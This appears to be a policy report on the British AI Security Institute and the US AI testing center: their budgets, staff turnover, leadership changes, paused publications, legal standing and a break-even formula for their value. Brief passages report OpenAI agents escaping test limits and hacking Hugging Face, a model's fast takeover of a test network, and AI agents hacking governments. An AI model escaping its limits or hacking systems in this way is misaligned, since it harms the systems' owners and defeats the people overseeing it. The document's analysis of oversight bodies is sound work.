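The institute has to keep recruiting because its staff join for limited tours of duty. A team of 100 needs 50 recruits a year to remain the same size if people stay for two years on average, or 25 if they stay for four. The institute has managed this so far, tripling its technical staff in about two years. But there appears to be no public count of how many people have left or where they went, which would be a better guide than staff growth to whether it can keep its expertise.

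Some departures are public. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create the institute, left in August 2024 after two years in government, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, is now at Meridian Labs. Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

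Beaumont has also been replaced. The institute now has two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) at the end of November. The institute changed its director and lost its full-time technology chief within a few months, during the pause in its riskiest tests and the dispute over access to American models. It still finished and published the Zero Energy results, which suggests that its work does not depend on one or two leaders.

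### The American center's budget and staff

The US center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) gives Britain almost six times as much as the US center. Both ratios are about right, and they differ mainly because Transformer also counts a loan to the US center. At roughly $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is $80 million, or eight times $10 million. Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, which brings the center's money for the year to about $15 million. The British £66 million, or about $88 million, is 5.9 times that amount.

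The center has no published headcount. Transformer writes that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, which would put the center at around 30 people if the comparison is with the 100 or so British technical staff. The Associated Press reports that some of the center's staff have left, but doesn't say how many. Those who remain include Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. Transformer describes the center's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington.

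With so few people, the center has fewer public results than its British partner. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the center found. This is only moderate evidence that the center found less, because developers may leave out findings from classified tests. In 2025 the center did find the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within a day.

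### Leadership changes at the US center

Axios reported that the center changed significantly after President Trump took office in January 2025, and that observers expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI development. Its new mission that June put more weight on innovation, but it kept testing models. It later faced serious disruption in its leadership.

In April 2026 the center appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and had not recently worked at an AI company.

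Fall resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a Commerce Department official said his appointment had been interim from the start. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but on 8 November the Associated Press found that the center still had none.

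Fall's departure may well have been planned, so it is weaker evidence of political interference than Burns's dismissal. The vacancy still causes problems, because Raman also has to run all of NIST, and an acting head who expects to hand over soon is poorly placed to resist the White House or to promise a new recruit what the job will be like in a year.

### The end of public reports

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed part of its website describing the center's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no reason. In June, officials told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Trump's 2 June executive order. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, citing unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

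The order gives the center some grounds to pause publishing scores on hacking, but it does not justify stopping every report. Publishing those scores could reveal what the order's classified tests measure, and the order lets the director of the NSA decide when to share the tests' results with developers and researchers. But a company deciding whether to use a Chinese open-weight model needs to know how easily outsiders can hijack it, and the center's earlier reports included that information.

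Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made a similar argument on 30 June in a letter to the national cyber director and the White House science adviser. His office published the full letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd accepted that the NSA should have a role, but wanted the center to publish as much of its research as possible. He wrote that the center's findings had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and gave other researchers something to build on. The letter came before Congress's questions about the missing reports, which the Associated Press dates to August.

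Early in the pause, on 23 July, the center and the British institute still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research. It is unclear whether the administration still regards the pause as temporary.

The Associated Press compares the center with the American road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Buyers can use those results to choose a safer car, and manufacturers know that they will. The center can still tell developers privately about a flaw, as it did with OpenAI, but it can no longer warn customers or show Congress what its funding has achieved.

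### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press also reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not identify. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he has requested from his science advisers. Four officials lead the Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

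Critics fear that the White House could use the arrangement to change or suppress findings that technology companies dislike. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued that such institutions should rely on nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

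Some evidence supports the argument for influence. When the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June, the center seems to have tested the model only days before, and Fall was briefed on what it could do. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little effect on the decision, which came from a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The center also had only a marginal role in the decisions about GPT-5.6. A technical body is not very useful, even if it is independent, when nobody consults it until a decision is nearly made.

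The British institute has moved in the same direction, more openly. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* explains that when Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the institute's parent department in July 2026, he transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office. It now belongs to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside a new AI Taskforce. Since the move it has published the Zero Energy results and its investigation of Mythos 5, both inconvenient for the developers, so being near the head of government evidently does not have to stop a testing body from publishing.

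The American arrangement is more worrying because the White House had already removed one director within days and officials had stopped the public reports. If someone in the White House now softened a finding, outsiders would have no published version to check. The new reporting line could still turn out well. Good signs would be a permanent director with technical experience, a larger budget request, and a published report that criticises an American model.

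### Britain's legal position

The British institute is part of a government department, and no act of Parliament defines its work, so Burnham could move it by reorganising his government. The Institute for Government, a British research organisation, criticised the breakup of the old department, whose creation it considered a rare example of a well-planned reorganisation. Its criticism is about the department as a whole, but the AI institute may have gained from the change, since AI minister Kanishka Narayan now attends Cabinet.

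The move revives an old conflict of interest. In 2023 the government separated the team that looked for AI's dangers from the people promoting its use in public services. Now the institute sits beside a taskforce meant to use AI for growth and public sector reform, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Narayan leads that taskforce and also speaks for the government on the institute's work. He could find it awkward to publicise a serious fault in a model that another part of his team wants hospitals to use.

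Ministers have repeatedly avoided giving the institute legal powers. When asked about such powers in July 2025, technology minister Feryal Clark said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That October, a member of the House of Lords asked about binding regulatory functions, and the government replied by describing the institute's commitment to scientific research. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records both exchanges.

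In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The incident revived the question of whether voluntary commitments were enough, which Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, put to Narayan in a letter of 4 September. The letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), also raised a conflict of interest involving Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Clifford's post is not at the institute, but his case shows that the people who advise the government on AI and those who work for the companies the institute tests come from the same small circle.

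In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", the Cabinet Office reported. The government was considering amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover AI systems that escape human control, and had asked the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to plan for serious incidents involving AI agents. But the business secretary has since rejected mandatory testing, arguing that Britain could lose access to American models.

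That objection does not apply to a more modest law. Parliament could establish the institute in law, as the government planned in 2024, without forcing any company to hand over a model. The same law could set out how ministers appoint and dismiss the institute's directors, and could protect its right to publish. This would place no burden on American developers, so Washington seems to have little reason to object.

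### The bills in Congress

The US center's legal standing is similarly weak. It originated in an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, and a president can revoke or replace such an order without Congress. No law sets out the center's duties. Congress gave it some recognition by providing up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, but that amount is a maximum and none of it is guaranteed.

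On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, which has support from both parties. It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. It would also rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and limit how many "critical technical experts" it could hire.

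Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient". He proposed one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove the limit on experts, but withdrew both because he did not yet know the right numbers. According to Transformer, House rules also kept the figure low, because a bill cannot authorize more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million for the center. Brian Babin, the chairman of the science committee, also supported a higher sum and promised to work on it before a full House vote.

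An authorization only permits Congress to spend up to a certain amount. A separate appropriations act supplies the funds, usually for one year, so the center could gain a $20 million authorization and still receive $10 million.

Even the full $20 million would be only a third more than the center has this year with its loan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, expects it would let the center do slightly more of its current work. The larger gain would be stability, because a president could no longer abolish the center by order, and a researcher thinking of leaving a company to work there could be more confident that the job would still exist in three years. The law would not stop the White House from dismissing a director or holding back a report unless Congress wrote those protections into it.

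A more ambitious proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would authorize $100 million, move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have the center license the private organizations that audit AI models. Leading developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft would also override many state AI laws. In Transformer's view, that provision lost the bill most Democrats' support and almost all chance of passing in the current Congress.

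Some members of Congress have discussed moving the center to another department, and Obernolte's committee bill would order a study of whether it should leave NIST. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning the public about an American product. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and national security experience, while the State and War departments know more about diplomacy and military uses. Another department might suit the center better, but moving could take a good deal of time from a team of about 30 people.

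By early December 2026 the committee's bill does not appear to have reached a vote of the full House. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. Funding for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October, is also unsettled as far as the public record shows. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the committee wants to support at NIST and two other science agencies, but that support may not include expanding the testing center. In November the Associated Press still reported the center's budget as $10 million a year.

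### What could be lost, and how quickly

The institutes' achievements differ greatly in how easily a government or company could undo them. The table starts with the most durable.

| What they have built | How they could lose it | How they could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Published results and software | Results go out of date; software needs upkeep | Run new tests; let outsiders maintain the code |
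| Political support | A new leader, a budget cut or an embarrassing incident | Slowly, or suddenly after an AI accident |
| Staff expertise | Better-paid jobs elsewhere | Years of recruitment |
| Independence | Dismissals, unpublished reports or private instructions | A legal guarantee and a record of open publication |
| Access to unreleased models | One request from the White House or refusal by a company | Weeks of diplomacy, if both then agree |

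Published work is the most likely to last because people all over the world have copies, so Inspect would survive the closure of the British institute. Scores for particular models lose their value within months, but research on how AI systems work can stay useful for longer. Beaumont lists two good examples from 2025, a persuasion experiment with more than 76,000 participants and a study with Anthropic of how a small amount of corrupted training data can affect a model. Unpublished results are much easier to lose. The British institute keeps a lot of its research private, and the American center has published only a minority of its evaluations. If the officials who understand those results leave, their successors may get little use from the files.

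Political support has been more durable than the frequent reorganisations suggest, at least in Britain. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded the institute, and two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, have kept it. The American center also survived a change of president, and the unanimous committee vote suggests that it has support from both parties in Congress. OpenAI has also asked for the center to get more money. Support is least secure in the White House, where it seems to depend on which advisers have the president's attention.

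Institutes usually lose expertise gradually, so they have time to notice and respond. Some of it also stays in the field when people leave. A tester who moves to METR can still find flaws in models, and one who joins OpenAI may help prevent them. The government loses more than the public does, because it no longer has someone who can explain a classified finding to a minister. The British institute has reduced this risk a little by running exercises for other officials on what future AI systems might do.

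Independence is harder to measure, since an institute can lose it and still keep its name, budget and staff. The American center's independence is already doubtful. The British institute looks more independent because it still publishes awkward results, but its independence rests on custom, which ministers could easily end. A law could protect the independence of both bodies better than a larger budget would.

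Access to models is the resource an institute can lose fastest. Britain's institute lost it in September but soon regained it. A longer interruption would do more damage because the institute would lose staff too. Many of its researchers accept lower pay partly for the chance to examine the most advanced models early. METR's staff now have employee-like access to Anthropic's models, so a British tester locked out for a year could get a closer look by moving to METR.

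## Were the gains worth the attention spent on creating the institutes?

Creating the institutes took public and political attention as well as money. Governments set them up after prominent researchers and company heads warned that AI might help people build terrible weapons or might escape human control. People who give such warnings win support for oversight, but they also tell governments and investors that AI may become enormously powerful, and some of those governments and investors will decide they should build it first.

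Suppose a minister hears that a future model could break into every hospital network in the country. She might pay for testers, but she might also fund a national AI program so that a hostile country doesn't get such a model first, and ministers abroad might then do the same. An investor might hear only that the model's owner will be very rich. If enough people reacted this way, dangerous models would arrive sooner, leaving less time to make them safe, and the world could be worse off even if the institutes did excellent work.

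### The surge of 2023

Public interest in AI rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other prominent people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In May hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Bletchley summit and the British institute followed in November, but the timing alone doesn't show that the warnings led to the institute's creation.

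Ministers first announced the taskforce that became the UK institute shortly before the pause letter, and promised it £100 million in April. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* justified the sum by economic growth, better public services and "sovereign" national capabilities. Ministers planned to spend it on AI infrastructure and on buying AI for public services. They did not mention the pause letter, although IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* did.

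The taskforce's purpose changed over the following months. According to the UK government, Sunak said when Ian Hogarth was appointed chair that we owe it to our children and grandchildren to ensure AI develops safely. In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Six days before the summit, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that leaders have a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers warn of such risks, and then announced the institute.

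This is the clearest public link between the warnings and the institute, but Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, also gave MPs a more commercial explanation. He said in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) that record investment had drawn the interest of the public and policymakers. He added that powerful models were already surprising their creators and that companies were expected to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the next ones.

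Most likely, Britain created its AI taskforce because of ChatGPT and the investment boom, and the warnings then helped turn it into a testing body. Without the warnings, the government would probably have spent more of the £100 million on promoting AI. Sunak also promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer in his October speech, but the government had already announced most of that money in its March budget, so the promise is poor evidence that the warnings started a race.

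In the US, the warnings were not taken seriously at first. According to City Journal, White House reporters laughed in 2023 when one of them raised a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, that everyone on earth would die unless AI development stopped. At Bletchley that November, the Biden administration announced its own institute.

The organisers of the Bletchley summit had wanted the attention. Clifford told MPs that the summit's most significant result was putting AI safety on the international agenda, and that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy with that alone. The later institutes presumably needed fewer new warnings, because other governments had already heard the case at Bletchley and seen a model they could copy.

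### A break-even formula

Let *B* be the risk that the institutes remove, and *A* the risk added by all the acceleration that warnings about AI have caused. Let *s* be the share of those warnings that the institutes needed, from 0 to 1. The institutes are a net gain if:

B > s × A

The right-hand side is the downside of the attention. It includes only a share of *A* because people warned about AI for many reasons and would have given many of the warnings even if nobody had proposed an institute. *B* should leave out any risk that someone else would have removed, and subtract any risk the institutes create, such as the risk the British institute created in July 2026.

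Both examples below use invented numbers. *A* and *B* are in chances per 10,000 of an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years.

| | B | A | s | s × A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example (invented) | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | Net gain of 1 |
| Second example (invented) | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | Net loss of 2 |

The institutes do equally good work in both examples and need the same share of the warnings, so *A* decides the result. With these values of *B* and *s*, they break even when *A* is 10. The other terms matter too, and halving *s* in the second example would make it break even. But *s* can't be more than 1, while people's estimates of *A* may differ by a factor of ten or more. Some may think *A* is negative, because the warnings made developers more careful and slowed them down.

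The formula assumes that each warning adds the same amount of acceleration, but the first credible warning may add far more than the hundredth. That would strengthen the case for the institutes, because investors and governments had already heard many warnings by 2023.

### Did the warnings speed AI up?

The best evidence that they did comes from before 2016. Alton writes in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders of DeepMind to their first funder. Sam Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) also traces some of the investor Peter Thiel's early bets on AI to Yudkowsky, who at first wanted to speed up the technology.

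Altman's reasoning closely fits the concern. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which he told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two men helped to found OpenAI that year, and it became another competitor in the race to develop AI.

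The field was so small that one introduction or email could matter a great deal. Altman recalled in Fortune (2025) that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to work on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. But Google was already working on AI, and Altman made his proposal because Google was ahead. Without the warnings, a similar race might have begun a few years later, or at about the same time with different companies.

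By late 2022 Altman was also giving ordinary business reasons. According to an email that Willison quotes, he told OpenAI's board that October, two months before ChatGPT came out, that he wanted to release a small model soon, before its rival Stability or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding.

ChatGPT's success then increased the pressure. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, and Clifford thought it could do so only because no significant competitor had a similar chatbot. He expected strong commercial pressure to release the next version early, since every month of testing would keep it from customers.

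The spending of the following years also has a mainly commercial explanation. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) attributes the plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to the pursuit of dominance in a new market. Quartz reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, justified about $200 billion of investment by citing strong demand and the return he expected. The backlog of customer contracts at Google's cloud business roughly doubled to $460 billion. Tom's Hardware reported that Meta's investors worried its spending was too high, so they evidently still cared about cost despite the prospect of very powerful AI.

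One way to sort these motives is to ask whether each would still apply if everyone believed AI was harmless. Jassy's would, and so would Altman's reason for wanting to beat Stability. Altman's 2015 argument mostly would not, because he began by asking whether AI could be stopped.

The warnings' influence on governments is the hardest to judge. In September 2026, when leading developers were asking for someone to slow the race, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US could not pause because China wouldn't. If China pulled ahead on AI, he said, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His belief that AI could decide which country is strongest may have come from the warnings, but AI's commercial and military uses could also have persuaded him. British ministers were already talking about competitiveness in April 2023, before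 the extinction statement.

Commercial success probably explains most of the acceleration since 2022, and the warnings had more influence earlier. This is a judgment about motives, which people don't always state honestly. Warnings, sales and investment also rose together after 2022, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. *A* could still be large if government rivalry added a lot of risk and the warnings caused much of that rivalry.

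### How much of the attention did the institutes need?

The estimates of *A* and *s* have to cover the same warnings. If *A* includes the early warnings that influenced DeepMind and OpenAI, *s* should be small, because those warnings came years before anyone proposed an institute. It is not zero, because the experts of 2023 built on that earlier work. If *A* covers only 2023, *s* is larger, because that year's warnings were a major reason for the British institute's purpose, but *A* is probably much smaller, because the commercial boom had already begun. Combining the acceleration from 2015 with the share from 2023 would greatly overstate the harm.

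The downside of spending attention on the institutes looks modest under either consistent way of counting, unless the warnings did a lot to push governments into a race. The demonstrated benefit, mostly repaired flaws, is also modest. The benefit is probably slightly larger than the downside, though a reasonable person could choose numbers that make it slightly smaller.

The institutes have also begun to add to the warnings themselves. In their November 2026 letter to Prime Minister Burnham, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI able to improve itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported. Burnham repeated their conclusions to MPs and had the letter published. Most governments will probably see it as a reason for caution, but it could encourage an ambitious one to speed up AI development.

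### The institutes beside company spending

The four companies' capital spending was $31 billion a decade ago and $359 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). By October 2026, they planned to spend about $740 billion that year, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is about 74,000 times the US center's $10 million budget and 8,400 times the British institute's £66 million.

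The ratio measures size, not value. Checking something usually costs far less than building it, and a cheap test can prevent an expensive accident. For example, the American center's work on ChatGPT Agent protected users at very little cost. But a center with a hundred times the budget could still be useless if nobody acted on its findings.

The $740 billion is also a poor measure of *A*. It covers buildings, chips and ordinary cloud services, and in Amazon's case robots and satellites. Only the part that the warnings caused belongs in the formula. If the warnings had caused 1% of the spending, which is another invented figure, that part would be $7.4 billion, or 740 times the center's budget. Even then, you would need to know how much risk a billion dollars of data centers adds and how much risk $10 million of testing removes. The gap in spending does show that institutes cannot examine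 everything the companies build, so they have to choose their tests well.

### A cheap and lasting gain?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri come closest to saying that creating the British institute was worth it. They call its creation "a more shrewd bet with each passing day", given that AI agents have hacked governments and terrorists have tried to misuse chatbots. They also say that the industry of testing firms and research groups that has grown up around the institute and the Bletchley summit supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. Only part of this is due to the institute, since Faculty, one of the firms they name, predates it.

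The institute's low cost is hard to dispute, but whether the gain will last is much less certain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves give the best reason for doubt when they warn that the institute can no longer take early access to models for granted. They suggest that it do more work that relies less on such access, such as helping private testing firms become trusted suppliers and developing ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They argue that the institute could be an honest broker because it doesn't belong to either of the AI superpowers. If it did this work well, more of the gain would survive another dispute with Washington.

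The institute was also cheap only in terms of money. If the warnings that helped create it pushed governments into a race, the harm from that race matters more than the institute's budget.

### Did the institutes give cover to a race?

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, thinks the existing bodies are far too weak. ControlAI's *The Race to AGI* argues that no institution has real authority over frontier research, and that companies undermine the little governance there is. On this view, a voluntary testing body helps a government look active while the race continues. An essay in Salon (2024) goes further and blames the people who warned of extinction for starting and sustaining the race.

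Other critics object to where the attention went. AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, argues that treating superintelligence as inevitable makes it seem more urgent than democratic governance, corporate accountability or the environment. It cites a research program backed by the British and Canadian institutes as one example. When the British institute changed its name in 2025, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, criticised the British institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory and warned of the risks of using frontier AI for national security.

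Sunak's October 2023 speech is the critics' best evidence. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and offered the institute's testing "instead". Three years of tests have greatly improved that understanding, but the government still rejects mandatory testing, now mainly to protect its access to American models. If the government finds a new reason to avoid a law when the old one weakens, the institute may be making it easier to delay legislation.

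The best reply is that Britain was unlikely to pass a strict law in 2023 even without an institute. In April of that year, ministers were planning to promote AI, and nothing suggests that they would otherwise have restrained developers. The companies also did not need political cover to invest, because they expected customers. The institute has not quieted demands for stronger measures. In July 2026, the PoliticsHome opinion article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* argued that the government must prepare for the possibility that developers cannot control their own systems.

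Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) makes a narrower and more persuasive version of the complaint. The British think tank accepts that people should take Anthropic's recent warning seriously, but objects to using it as an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. An institute can help by checking the warning independently, but it makes matters worse if its tests mainly serve one country's claim to be ahead, which was a problem with the American center's first report on DeepSeek.

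### Ready for a crisis still to come

Several British officials have defended the institute mainly as a way to prepare for AI risks. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, said people would expect MI5, GCHQ and the institute to be thinking deeply already about AI systems that might evade human control, according to the House of Lords Library. Narayan told Parliament that December that the UK needed to be prepared for the risks and that the institute's job was to build the evidence, according to Parallel Parliament. The institute wrote in 2024 that it wanted governments to have "a developed reflex for responding", based on agreeing in advance which harms matter and how to detect them.

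If this is right, the repairs made so far are a small part of *B*. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a serious AI crisis in the next 20 years, and an experienced institute would cut the chance of that crisis becoming a catastrophe from 20% to 18%. The institute would lower the overall chance of catastrophe by 5% × 2%, or 10 in 10,000, more than enough to outweigh the loss in the second example above. If it cut the 20% only to 19.9%, the reduction would be 0.5 in 10,000, too little even in the first example. These numbers are also invented, and no one has good ones. A supporter can therefore use the prospect of a crisis to justify almost any institute, including one that turns out to be useless.

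Governments may not have time to prepare once an AI crisis has started. Ministers modelled the original taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which the government created after the pandemic had begun, but a crisis involving AI could leave much less time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of the Zero Energy network took little more than five hours, which is too short to recruit and train a team of testers.

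Events in November 2026 gave some support to the case for readiness. The directors' letter helped Burnham explain why he would put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Universities or companies could have given the government similar advice, but few outsiders have tested as many unreleased models as the institute has, and companies have a financial interest in the answer.

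The best reply is that advising a government is only the first part of responding to a crisis. The institute cannot order a developer to stop a model, and Britain can do little alone about models built elsewhere. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes the G20 presidency as a chance to lead, but says that Britain needs the support of the US and China. Burnham wants an agreement under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and AI stays out of the hands of bad actors. He has accepted that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards sooner, before the G20 meets in Miami.
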